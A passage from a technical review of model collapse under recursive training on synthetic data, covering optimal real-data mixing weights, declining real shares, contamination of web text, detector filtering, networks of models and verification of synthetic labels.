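with κ taken at z = λ/w. The error stays finite for every positive w, and one weight minimises it. That weight tends to 0.618 as λ goes to zero and to 1 as λ grows, because a strong penalty removes most of the noise and leaves mainly bias, which real labels reduce. The table uses the same example as before, with d = 2n and |β|² = σ² = 1 (own calculation).

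| Method | Weight w on real labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 1 | 1.50 |
| Minimum norm | 0.618 | 1.12 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.70 (best) | 0.76 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 (best penalty for real labels alone) | 1 | 0.78 |

Adding a penalty lowers the error much more than mixing does. At λ = 1, mixing reduces it by only 6%.

The best weight on real labels also rises with the signal-to-noise ratio |β|²/σ². At λ = 1 and d = 2n, it is 0.59 for a ratio of 0.25 and 0.81 for a ratio of 2. Above a ratio of about 4.7, it is exactly 1, so synthetic labels don't help. The penalty λ = 1 is then more than twice the best penalty for real labels alone, and mixing would shrink the coefficients even further. If λ is instead set to the best penalty for real labels alone, the best weight is always below 1, so synthetic labels do help (own calculations).

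### Why real labels should get at least half the weight

Garg and colleagues prove that the best weight on real data, w, is at least one half for inputs with equal variances and for two models with unequal variances. The new noise in each round is proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which is the same for w = 0.4 as for w = 0.6. But the smaller weight keeps more of the previous model's noise and shrinks the signal more, so any w below one half is worse than 1 − w.

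The best weight is close to one half when the signal is weak and the penalty is fairly strong. The paper shows this for n = 200, d = 240, 400 and 800, and a noise variance of 64 with |β|² = 1. As λ increases from zero, the best weight falls from 0.618 towards 0.5, then rises to 1.

The lower bound of one half depends on there being one synthetic label per real label, with equal noise. If the previous model supplied ten independently noisy labels for each input, their average would be less noisy, and the best weight on the real labels for minimum-norm interpolation would fall to 0.27, as for the Gaussian mean with k = 0.1 (own calculation).

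### Features with unequal variances

In the random-effects model, each coefficient is drawn independently with mean zero and variance |β|²/d. The signal then has no preferred direction, and the spread of the input variances affects the error only through the function f. This effect can be small. For example, at λ = 1, d = 2n and |β|² = σ², the best weight is still about 0.70 when half the features have variance 1.8 and half have 0.2 (own calculation).

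The spiked-covariance model gives one direction variance 1 + s and every other direction variance 1. A single direction has a negligible effect on the total noise, so only the bias changes, and only if part of β lies along the spike. With s = 5 and the same λ and d/n, the best weight is 0.70 if β is orthogonal to the spike and 0.95 if β lies entirely along it (own calculation). In this example, the direction of β affects the best weight far more than the spread of the variances does. Along the spike, each unit of the squared coefficient counts six times as much in the predictions, so additional shrinkage increases the error more.

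Another simulation, with n = 400 and ten rounds, used inputs that were all correlated with each other. This makes the largest variance grow with d, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the formula still predicted the error accurately.

### Fixed real labels

Garg and colleagues also analyse minimum-norm interpolation in three other settings. In the first, the loop reuses the original inputs and real labels, and only the synthetic labels are new. The noise part of the error settles at

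σ² × n/(d − n)/(2w − w²)

for equal variances, while the bias stays the same. The error remains bounded for any positive w, but it is lowest at w = 1, so synthetic labels never help. This matches the Gaussian mean with a fixed real sample. A simulation with n = 500 and 50 rounds agreed with the formula.

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) seems to contradict this result. It retrains a ridge model once on a mixture of the real labels and the model's own predictions for the same inputs. Whenever a small change in the ridge penalty λ would change the original model's test error, the best mixture gives a strictly lower error.

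Their method adds no noise to the predictions and allows weights outside the range 0 to 1, so mixing can correct a badly chosen penalty. In the one-coefficient example, a weight of 2 on the real labels and −1 on the predictions raises the share of the coefficient kept from 80% to 96% (own calculation). On data about blog posts and crime rates, Dang and colleagues found negative weights on the predictions when the penalty was strong. Their method cannot improve a minimum-norm interpolator, because its predictions on the training inputs already equal the labels (own argument).

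### New inputs with fresh labels

In the second setting, every round draws n new inputs, and each receives both a real and a synthetic label. For inputs with equal variances, the error approaches

[|β|² × (1 − n/d) + σ² × (w² + (1 − w)²) × n/(d − n)]/[1 − (1 − w)² × n/d]

Collapse is avoidable, and the best weight is always between one half and 1, so some synthetic data always help (own calculation from the formula). The best weight now depends on d/n and the signal-to-noise ratio. With d = 2n and |β|² = σ² = 1, the best weight is 0.61, which lowers the error from 1.50 to 1.11. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, it is 0.67 at d = 1.5n and 0.78 at d = 3n (own calculations). Garg and colleagues simulated the last two cases with n = 1,500 and 20 rounds, and the errors followed the formula.

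Mixing does not reduce the bias, even though new inputs cover new directions, because each minimum-norm fit starts from zero and discards the previous model's estimates in directions outside the span of the current inputs. Training that continued from the previous coefficients would keep those estimates (own argument).

Under replacement, the loop forgets the signal completely, but the error stays finite, at 3.00 in the example with d = 2n.

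### New inputs with only some freshly labelled

In the third setting, each round draws n new inputs with real labels and n different inputs with labels from the previous model. The next model fits all 2n points. Garg and colleagues prove that, for inputs with equal variances, the error grows without limit if d/n is between 2 and about 2.618, the square of the golden ratio. In this range, the models collapse even though half the data in every round are real.

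The previous model's squared error enters the next round multiplied by

n(d − n)/[d(d − 2n)]

which is above 1 in exactly this range. Near the interpolation threshold, where 2n equals d, disagreements between real and synthetic labels produce very large coefficients. The error therefore also diverges when 2n is slightly above d. With d = 300, the error diverges if each source supplies between about 115 and 200 points per round. The upper end of this range follows from the one-round formula in *Strong Model Collapse* (own calculations).

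Above d/n = 2.618, the error stays bounded, but the synthetic points still increase it. At d = 3n and |β|² = σ² = 1, the error levels off at 7.0, compared with 1.17 for the n real points alone. The real points alone also give a lower error at every higher ratio. Giving the synthetic points a smaller weight in the loss would not reduce the error, because a model that fits every label exactly does so whatever the weights are (own calculations). The paper's simulations, with n = 100, show the error growing exponentially in the unstable range.

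A related problem arises when a modeller selects the most relevant variables and then fits a model to those alone. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study repeated minimum-norm fits to new inputs under replacement. As the signal fades, the ranking of variables by their correlation with the synthetic labels drifts from the true ranking. The selection step can then drop relevant variables, which no later fit can recover. They observed this drift with a nonlinear label generator on a dataset of 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements.

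Keeping real labels on a fixed fraction of the observations preserves part of the true ranking, but the sample stays the same size, so small differences between variables remain hard to detect. Accumulating data makes them easier to detect, but according to Zhang and Chen, it prevents the loss only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. A larger sample cannot correct a ranking that correlations between the variables have reversed.

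## How little real data is enough (2025 to 2026)

The recursion for fresh-data mixing gives a finite error for any positive weight on real data. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that a single outside data point per round may prevent collapse, even as the number of synthetic points goes to infinity. By their definition, a loop avoids collapse if its parameters do not drift to extreme values, so the fitted model can still be very inaccurate.

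### One outside data point in every round

The result concerns exponential families with parameters η and a data summary T(y). Under replacement, maximum likelihood sets η so that the model's average of T matches the average in the latest data. The next batch therefore has the same expected average, but sampling noise moves its actual average up or down. If T is bounded, this movement stops only when every data point has the same value of T.

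One example is the Ising model from physics, where a data point is a row of N spins, each up or down. If the spins do not interact, the loop ends with all spins up or all down, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to N × m. The probability of ending with all spins up equals the share of up spins at the start.

In the general loop, each round adds n points from an outside distribution q to the m synthetic ones. For large m, the parameters follow

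η(t + 1) = η(t) − (1/m) × I⁻¹∇U + noise with covariance I⁻¹/m

where I is the Fisher information in one observation and ∇U is the gradient of

U(η) = ½ log det I − log p(η) + n × D(q, η)

Here D(q, η) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted model from q, and p(η) is a prior density, if the modeller uses one. The first term comes from the bias of maximum likelihood. After many rounds, η varies from round to round with a probability density proportional to

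p(η)² × exp(−2n × D(q, η))

If this expression has no finite total, it cannot be a probability density, and the loop collapses.

The number of synthetic points does not appear in the result. One outside point shifts the parameters by order 1/m, and one round of sampling adds noise with variance of order 1/m. Over m rounds, both effects add up to order 1, whatever m is. Without a prior, the density has the same shape as the likelihood of 2n typical real observations, so the loop's long-run uncertainty about η is roughly the same as it would be with 2n real points (own interpretation).

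The theory assumes that each round adds new outside points. The Ising simulation, with ten spins, added a point whose spins summed to −6 (up is +1, down is −1). Reusing one real point can give a very different result. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, if the reused point is a head, the model eventually produces only heads, because tails can disappear from the synthetic data and nothing brings them back. For a Gaussian mean with known variance V, reusing one real point gives a long-run error of 1.5V, compared with 0.5V for a new point in every round (own calculations).

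### Priors as a substitute for real data

A prior affects the loop much as an outside point does. Jangjoo and colleagues consider maximum a posteriori estimation, which adds log p(η) to the log-likelihood in every round and includes penalties such as ridge as special cases. A prior's influence ordinarily fades as the sample grows, but in the loop the modeller applies it again in each round, so its effect builds up as the original data lose influence.

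With a prior and no outside data, the long-run density is proportional to p(η)². The loop avoids collapse, but the final model reflects the prior and keeps no information from the real data. The same happens in ridge regression under replacement, where the coefficient ends up as noise around zero.

Some priors do not prevent collapse. If the data are Poisson counts and the prior on their mean is exponential, the fitted mean still goes to zero. Once all m synthetic counts are zero, every later count is zero too. Adding one new outside count per round prevents this collapse, and the fitted mean then follows a gamma distribution.

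The work was published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, with a new subtitle and Di Sarra as a fourth author. Foffano gives the full citation in *Lost in Retraining*, a news article from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics that shares the paper's main title. King's College London reports in a press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one outside point prevents collapse "in all cases". The coin with a fixed real point is a counterexample, so the point must at least be new in every round for the claim to hold. The university also mentions similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network.

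### The accuracy that one point buys

For a Gaussian mean, the fresh-data recursion shows how much one new real point per round helps. When a modeller pools it with m synthetic points, the error settles at

V × (m + 1)/(2m + 1)

which is close to V/2 for any large m. Two real points would give the same accuracy. The table follows a loop whose first model trained on 1,000 real points and whose later rounds each use 1,000 synthetic points (own calculation).

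| Squared error of the mean, relative to V | Replacement | One new real point, pooled | One new real point, best constant weight (3.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Round 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Round 100 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Round 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| Limit | infinite | 0.50 | 0.031 |

For the first hundred rounds, the pooled point makes little difference. It stops the error from growing only after about m rounds, when the error is already several hundred times that of the first model. Giving the real point a higher weight limits the error much sooner, but the modeller must know which point is real.

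The best weight for the real point is again close to √k, or about 3% in this example. At much lower weights, sampling noise from the synthetic data builds up to about V/(2wm). Pooling gives the real point a weight of only 0.1%.

The effect on diversity is more severe. With one new real toss of a fair coin per round and a very large m, the fitted probability of heads is eventually equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For word frequencies, the chance that two words drawn from the model are identical settles at (1 + 2nS)/(1 + 2n), where S is the same chance under the true distribution. At n = 1, the model's chance is at least one third, even if the true vocabulary is so large that S is almost zero (own calculations).

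These formulas are familiar from population genetics. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares real data with immigration, which brings lost variants back into a small population. In this analogy, the number of real examples per round, n, matters more than their share. A word with true frequency f usually stays close to extinction unless nf is above one half, which means the word appears on average more than once in every two rounds of real data. For f = 1%, this requires more than 50 real words per round. With only one real word per round, the word's fitted frequency is below a hundredth of its true value about 85% of the time (own calculations).

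The paper also tested how much real data a variational autoencoder needs. When trained only on its own images, the model went from thirty modes (separate clusters of images) to one within fifteen rounds. Mixing in about 10% real data preserved all thirty. A simpler model that copies items from round to round needed 5%, and the paper attributes the difference to the autoencoder's tendency to sharpen the distribution. In a test with 1,000 items in ten topics, concentrating the real data on one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all topics saved 7%.

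### Why a declining real share fails when old data are discarded

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) proves that gradually reducing the share of real data to zero fails in the long run, even if a small constant share is enough to keep the error bounded.

The paper first identifies two sources of information loss in a Gaussian loop, drift in the mean and contraction of the variance, and finds that they contribute equally. This is because, when a one-dimensional Gaussian is fitted to N points, the errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2N) to the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence. In d dimensions with a full covariance matrix, the error in the covariance adds (d + 1)/2 times as much as the error in the mean, so the two are equal only in one dimension or when the coordinates are fitted separately (own calculation).

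The paper then describes each round as lossy compression, because the next model is fitted to a finite sample that cannot convey its predecessor's parameters exactly. According to the paper, the standard fit is already an optimal compression step and no estimator can fundamentally slow the loss, so collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention. The result for priors is compatible with this, because a prior can keep the parameters in a sensible range but cannot recover the information lost in sampling.

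Mixing in real data is such an intervention. Suppose that each round trains on N points in total, a share w(t) of them new and real, and discards everything older. Under pooling, the error of a Gaussian mean follows (own calculation)

e(t) = (1 − w(t))² × e(t − 1) + V/N

The noise term V/N stays the same in every round. As w(t) falls, the loop removes less of the accumulated error, which therefore grows. With w(t) = 1/t, the solution is

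e(t) = (V/N) × (t + 1)(2t + 1)/(6t)

which grows like t/3. The declining share only cuts the growth under replacement to a third.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* also proves that, for the Gaussian model, a constant share of real data outperforms any declining share that uses the same total amount. For a small share w, the error is about V/(2wN), so halving w raises the error more than doubling w lowers it. With N = 100, the 1/t schedule uses 519 real points over 100 rounds and ends with an error of 33.8V/N. A constant share of 4.2% after the first round uses the same total and ends at 12.1V/N. The declining schedule does better for the first 32 rounds because it uses most of its real data early.

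If only the last model matters, a modeller could do better than a constant share by saving the 419 later real points for the final rounds. Using only real data in the last four rounds would bring the error back to V/N (own calculations).

The paper reports that experiments on variational autoencoders, diffusion models and GPT-2 agreed with its predictions.

### When a declining share can work

A declining share of real data can still work, because growing batches reduce the noise. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) considers a next-token model that learns from unlimited data and so has no sampling noise. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − w(t), where w(t) is the share. The gap closes if and only if the shares sum to infinity. A share of 1/t closes it, but a share of 1/t² from round 2 on would leave half of the initial gap forever (own calculation).

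With finite samples, the sampling noise must vanish too. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives an example for a model with finitely many outcomes, where a real share of 1/(t + 2) is enough if the batch size is (t + 2)². The share falls as t grows, but the number of real points per round, t + 2, rises. Under pooling with small real shares, the long-run error is about V/(2n), where n is the number of real points per round. Without old data, the error can therefore vanish only if n grows without limit (own calculation).

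### Vanishing shares with and without memory

Under accumulation, the real share of the pool also falls like 1/t, yet the error stays below π²/6 times its first value. This is consistent with the result for declining shares because accumulation keeps the old samples, so each new batch is a smaller part of the pool and its noise adds less to the error. In a loop that discards old data, the noise from each round is not diluted in this way.

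The table compares four loops with 100 new points per round (own calculation).

| Loop | Real points collected in 100 rounds | Real share in round 100 | Error after 100 rounds, relative to V/N | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 100 | 0 | 100 | grows like t |
| Old data discarded, new real share 1/t | 519 | 1% | 33.8 | grows like t/3 |
| Old data discarded, constant new real share | 519 | 4.2% | 12.1 | stays at 12.1 |
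| Accumulation, no new real data | 100 | 1% | 1.63 | rises to 1.645 |

In round 100, the second and fourth loops have the same share of real data, but the one that accumulates data has a twentieth of the other's error and has used a fifth as much real data. One can therefore infer little about the error from the share of real data without also knowing how long the loop keeps its data.

Accumulation without new real data keeps the error bounded but cannot reduce it to zero. Turgeman and Tirer found the exact condition for that in a Gaussian loop that adds a mixture of new real and synthetic points to the pool and treats them all alike. The fitted mean and covariance converge to the truth if and only if the sum over all rounds of

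(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

is infinite. For batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/t. Any constant real share in the new batches is then enough, and so is one that falls like 1/log t. If it falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and the error levels off above zero.

Convergence can be extremely slow. With a constant real share w in the new batches, round t multiplies the inherited error by about 1 − w/t. Over many rounds, these factors shrink the squared error like t^(−2w). The squared error from new sampling noise falls like 1/t, so the slower of the two determines the rate:

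- above w = 1/2, the error falls like 1/t, as with real data alone
- at w = 1/2, it falls like (log t)/t
- below w = 1/2, it falls like t^(−2w)

Turgeman and Tirer calculate that halving the error takes 32 times as much data at w = 10% and about 10¹⁵ times as much at w = 1%. In practice, a 1% share is therefore hardly better than none. In their example with 20 initial points and 10 new ones per round, the error rises by 25% at w = 10% and by 62% at w = 1% before falling.

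They also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in this way. Image quality improved over the first model's whenever the new batches contained some real images, but more slowly when they contained fewer. When most new images were synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that a better training procedure or a larger model might change this.

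### The cost of not knowing which data are real

The slow rates for small w apply to an estimator that treats all data as real. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) ask how well the best possible estimator can do if it knows what fraction of each batch is real but not which points are real. They study distributions over a finite number of outcomes and measure the minimax loss, the lowest expected squared error that an estimator can guarantee whatever the true distribution is.

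In their accumulation setting, batch i contains N(i) points, each of which is real with probability w(i). If the real points are labelled as such, the minimax loss is of order 1 divided by the sum of N(i)w(i), the expected number of real points. If they are not labelled, they construct estimators with a loss of at most 1 divided by the sum of N(i)w(i)². No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case, as long as the real share does not fall too quickly.

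The square arises because the estimator has to remove the synthetic data's contribution. The expected frequencies in a new batch are w times the true ones plus (1 − w) times those of the previous model. Since the previous model is known, the estimator can subtract its part and divide the rest by w. Dividing by w multiplies the variance of the sampling noise by 1/w², so N points count as only Nw² real ones (own derivation).

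If the share of real data is constant, not knowing which points are real changes the error by at most a constant factor, which can be as large as 1/w. The table compares the three approaches for 100 points per round, all real in round 1 and 10% real afterwards (own calculation).

| Error relative to the first model's | Round 100 | Round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All points treated as real | 0.78 | 0.31 |
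| Real share known, previous model's part subtracted | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Real points identified | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Most of the long-run loss in the first row therefore comes from ignoring the real share, not from being unable to identify individual real points. However, subtraction requires an accurate value for w and synthetic data from a known model, and web text rarely meets either condition.

If the real share declines, the gap between the second and third approaches grows without limit. For batches that grow like t² with a real share of 1/t, the loss falls like 1/t² if the real points are identified and like 1/t if they are not. Kanabar and Gastpar count the slower rate as collapse in the sense of a worse scaling law, even though the error still goes to zero. If the share falls faster still, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, but under mild conditions the lower bound still shows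 a gap. Under those conditions, an estimator with n unidentified real points does no better, up to a constant factor, than one with √n identified real points.

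## Where the real data come from (2025 to 2026)

The theorems on mixing assume that a developer can obtain real data. Fixed-set mixing and accumulation require the original dataset, while fresh-data mixing requires new real data in every round. Fixed-set mixing and the best weight for fresh data also require knowing which data are real.

For text, stored original data are the easiest to find. Common Crawl has archived public web pages since 2008, and the pages from before 2022 contain almost no text written by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two as machine-written. But old pages contain nothing about later events, so developers also need new text, and much of that now comes from language models.

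### Machine-written text on the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

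According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. The detector, Open Pangram, scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the analysis flagged every page that scored at least 0.2. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 1%. Open Pangram agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96% of 62,370 pages. Most of those pages were human-written, so the two detectors would agree on many of them by chance.

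*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured new pages more directly, using the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive. It estimated that about 35% of newly published English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew's 35% also covers pages from 2023, when the share was much lower, so the share among 2026 pages is probably higher.

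Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for detector errors. For August 2026, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. Since January 2025, the overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year.

The 32.8% figure is more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used Open Pangram and the same archive. In tests on labelled English texts, the detector found about 73% of the fully AI-generated ones. If it missed the same proportion in Pew's sample, the true share there would be about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the total. If people wrote all of those pages, the share among all English pages would be about 19% (own calculations). The remaining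 gap may come from differences in detection thresholds and text extraction.

Developers can reduce contamination by choosing their sources. Visokay and colleagues estimated contamination at 29.5% for .com pages but about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. The estimate was also lower for the most linked-to websites (11.6%) than for the least linked-to ones (27.5%).

### Synthetic data in the "real" batch

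Suppose that a fraction q of each supposedly real batch comes from the previous model. If the modeller gives the batch weight w, the pull towards the truth falls from w to w(1 − q). For the Gaussian mean with fresh data, the long-run error becomes (own calculation, as is the table)

(V/n) × (w² + (1 − w)²k)/[1 − (1 − w(1 − q))²]

The table uses k = 1 and compares the golden ratio weight with training on the "real" batch alone.

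| Synthetic share q of the "real" batch | Pull at w = 0.618 | Relative error at w = 0.618 | Relative error, "real" batch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| 35% | 0.402 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 0.309 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 0.062 | 4.41 | 5.26 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

At today's level of contamination, the error would rise by about a third, but the loop would remain stable.

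Text from a fixed older model leaves the error floor described in *Strong Model Collapse*. If that model's mean is off by b, the loop's long-run mean is off by qb for any positive weight on the batch (own calculation).

### When training on a contaminated source improves the model

*From Collapse to Improvement* considers a developer who cannot tell real data from synthetic. In round t, each of the n(t) training points is real with probability w and otherwise comes from the previous model. The developer treats all points alike when training the next model.

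The main theorem concerns a model with finitely many outcomes, such as the next token in a fixed context. Let R(t) be the expected squared error, summed over the outcomes, and let V be the chance that two real draws differ. Then

R(t) = V/n(t) + (1 − 1/n(t)) × (1 − w)² × R(t − 1), starting from R(1) = V/n(1)

If every round uses the same large number of points and a share w of them are real, the error settles at about 1/(w(2 − w)) times that of the first model, which was trained only on real data. The ratio is 1.14 when 65% of the points are real, 1.33 at 50% and 5.3 at 10%, so repeated training makes the model worse than the first one. At 10%, however, training on the real points alone would raise the error to ten times that of the first model, so the synthetic points still help (own calculations).

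Later models can improve on the first if their training sets are larger. With a constant real share w, the long-run error falls below the first model's once each later set has more than about 1/(w(2 − w)) times as many points as the first. This requires 14% more points at a real share of 65%, and 50 times as many at 1% (own calculation). If the sets grow without limit and the real share stays above some positive level, the error goes to zero.

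The paper also proves two more general results. The first applies when the new data depend only on the old data, in a known way. For any estimate from such data and any convex loss, some estimate from the old data alone is at least as good. Averaging the new estimate over all the synthetic samples that the old data might have produced gives such an estimate. The result also applies to accumulation without fresh data.

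The second result assumes unlimited samples and maximum likelihood fitting. If a positive share of the data is real, refitting cannot raise the expected loss on real data. The previous model already fits its own output as well as any model can, so a new model can fit the mixture better only by fitting the real part better.

A test with a GPT-2-style model on film plots adds little evidence. Replacing real data with synthetic data made the predictions much worse, even though the synthetic dataset grew. But the paper gives the real share in one mixed setting as both 75% and 25%, and it reports both that the setting with a declining real share did not improve and that it did.

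### Detectors as filters

A detector can remove suspected synthetic data before training. If it keeps a fraction g of the real points and h of the synthetic ones, *From Collapse to Improvement* gives the new real share as

wg/(wg + (1 − w)h)

With w = 65% and Open Pangram's measured error rates for English (g = 95.5% and h = 27.5%), filtering raises the real share to 87% but shrinks the training set by 28%. In the model with finitely many outcomes, this raises the long-run error from 1.14V/N to 1.42V/N, where N is the number of points before filtering. A perfect filter would raise it to 1.54V/N, because synthetic data without systematic errors carry information from earlier real batches (own calculations).

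Filtering helps if the synthetic data have a systematic error. If each round of generation shifts the estimate by δ, the filter reduces the accumulated shift from 0.54δ to 0.16δ. This outweighs the extra noise once δ² exceeds about V/N, so in a large dataset filtering helps even if the shift is small (own calculation). Web text may well have such errors. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages.

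Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a detector in a training loop. They repeatedly fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on mixtures of Wikipedia text and generated continuations. The detector correctly classified 95% of texts from familiar kinds of data, and 86% when the topics and generator were unfamiliar. They drew a new training set at random, favouring texts that the detector classified as human-written, rather than deleting suspicious texts.

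After nine rounds of recursive training, this method gave lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than training on the whole mixture in all twelve settings, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of them and by 26% in the other. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, it also did better than a perfect filter. However, it drew 1.5 times as many examples as the mixture contained, or about three times as many as a perfect filter would keep. Additional training may therefore explain part of the gain (own argument). The tests covered only fine-tuning of small models.

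Detectors can also remove the rare cases that mixing should protect. Open Pangram flagged as AI-generated 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that combined English with another language, although nearly all of these pages were presumably human-written. It also detected only 36% of AI-generated test texts in other languages.

Detection also becomes harder as models improve. *From Collapse to Improvement* points out that even an ideal classifier cannot reliably separate two nearly identical distributions. Undetected synthetic data then do less harm in each training round, but small systematic errors can still accumulate.

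Another approach changes the training loss and needs neither a detector nor labels. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of one such method, Truncated Cross-Entropy, which gives less weight to predictions about which the model is already very confident. In the study, the proportion of synthetic data that models tolerated before showing signs of collapse rose to more than 2.3 times its previous level. The method delays collapse but does not replace lost information.

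### Several models that train on each other's output

Web text comes from many models, not just the developer's previous one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network. An arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output in every round. Sources of real data and models that never retrain have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and both count as stable sources.

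By their definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. A retraining model collapses if no chain of arrows connects it to a stable source. Every model that learns from such a model, directly or through others, also collapses. No other models collapse.

A model can therefore train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as every retraining model upstream is connected to a stable source. A model can also collapse even if it trains on real data. In one of the paper's examples, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on both real data and the output of one of the three. The error in the group of three grows and eventually reaches the fourth model.

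A model that takes some of its data from a closed model can drift slowly. Suppose that it trains on n points per round, 90% of them fresh real data and 10% output from a single closed model, which also uses n points per round and trains under replacement. For a Gaussian mean, the first model's error is about 2V/n after 100 rounds and 11V/n after 1,000, compared with 100V/n and 1,000V/n for the closed model. Adding more models to a closed group also slows the drift but does not stop it. If ten models each train on equal shares of output from all ten, their errors grow at a tenth of the usual rate (own calculations).

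Adding one arrow can change the outcome for the whole network. In another example, several models learn from a teacher that never retrains, and none of them collapses. If the teacher starts learning from one of its students, the two form a closed loop and all the models collapse, including one that also receives real data.

The proofs cover least squares at finite sample sizes and a broad class of estimators, including generalised linear models, in large samples. For least squares, they assume that each incoming source supplies at least a fixed share of the training data and that sample sizes grow more slowly than the number of rounds. All models must estimate the same true distribution without systematic error. A frozen model can count as a stable source even if it is inaccurate, because its error does not grow. But if later models use ever larger samples, the errors they inherit from the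 frozen model limit how accurate they can become (own argument).

Most general-purpose models trained on the open web probably have some connection to human text. Closed groups are more likely in specialised fine-tuning, where developers may train only on generated answers.

### Verification as outside information

Synthetic data can improve a model if something outside the training loop selects them. The theorem that rules out gains from purely synthetic data does not apply then, because the selection depends on the truth. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that checks generated answers in linear regression.

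A first model trains by least squares on n real points with noise variance 1. It then labels m new inputs, and the modeller adds random noise with standard deviation τ to the labels. The verifier accepts a label if it lies within a distance r of the true value x·β. A second model trains on the accepted points alone. Without verification, the test error would be of order

d/n + dτ²/m

as under replacement. With verification, if τ is at least as large as both r and the first model's typical error √(d/n), the test error is of order

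(d/n) × (r/τ)⁴ + drτ/m

provided that the verifier accepts enough points. The added noise matters because it produces labels on both sides of the truth. The verifier keeps those close to the true value, so the accepted labels centre on the truth instead of on the first model's prediction.

For example, with τ = 1 and r = 0.5, the verifier accepts about 38% of the labels. On average, the accepted labels retain 8% of the first model's error, or 0.65% of its squared error. With the sizes used in the paper's simulations (d = 20, n = 2,000 and m = 3 million), the test error falls from 0.01 to about 0.000066. Reaching that error without verification would take about 300,000 real points (own calculations). If the procedure is repeated with r small enough relative to τ, the influence of the first model's error shrinks exponentially.

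The benefit depends on the amount of noise. If there is too little noise, the generated labels stay close to the first model's predictions. A strict verifier then mainly accepts inputs the model already got right, and the error remains near d/n. Too much noise increases the second term of the error and leaves fewer accepted points.

Updating only some of the coefficients, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, limits the benefit further. The frozen coefficients keep their original errors, which also affect the points that the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier can then increase the error in the updated coefficients. In one of the regimes that Sheen and Zhou analyse, with s updated coefficients, the noise part of the error is of order

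srτ/m + sτ(d − s)/(mnr)

As r decreases, the first term falls and the second rises. They balance when r is about √((d − s)/n), so making the check stricter beyond that point is counterproductive.

The theory assumes a verifier that measures every error exactly but outputs only whether a label passes. Known answers to mathematics problems or automated tests for code can come close to this, but a second language model is a less reliable judge. If the verifier compares labels with x·(β + b) instead of x·β, a strict check pulls the new model towards β + b, and more synthetic data cannot remove that error (own argument).

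Verification also cannot provide everything that real data do. In this set-up, the new inputs come from the true input distribution, so the verifier only has to check the answers. A generative model must also produce the inputs, in realistic proportions. If it no longer generates a rare case, the verifier has no examples of that case to accept (own argument).
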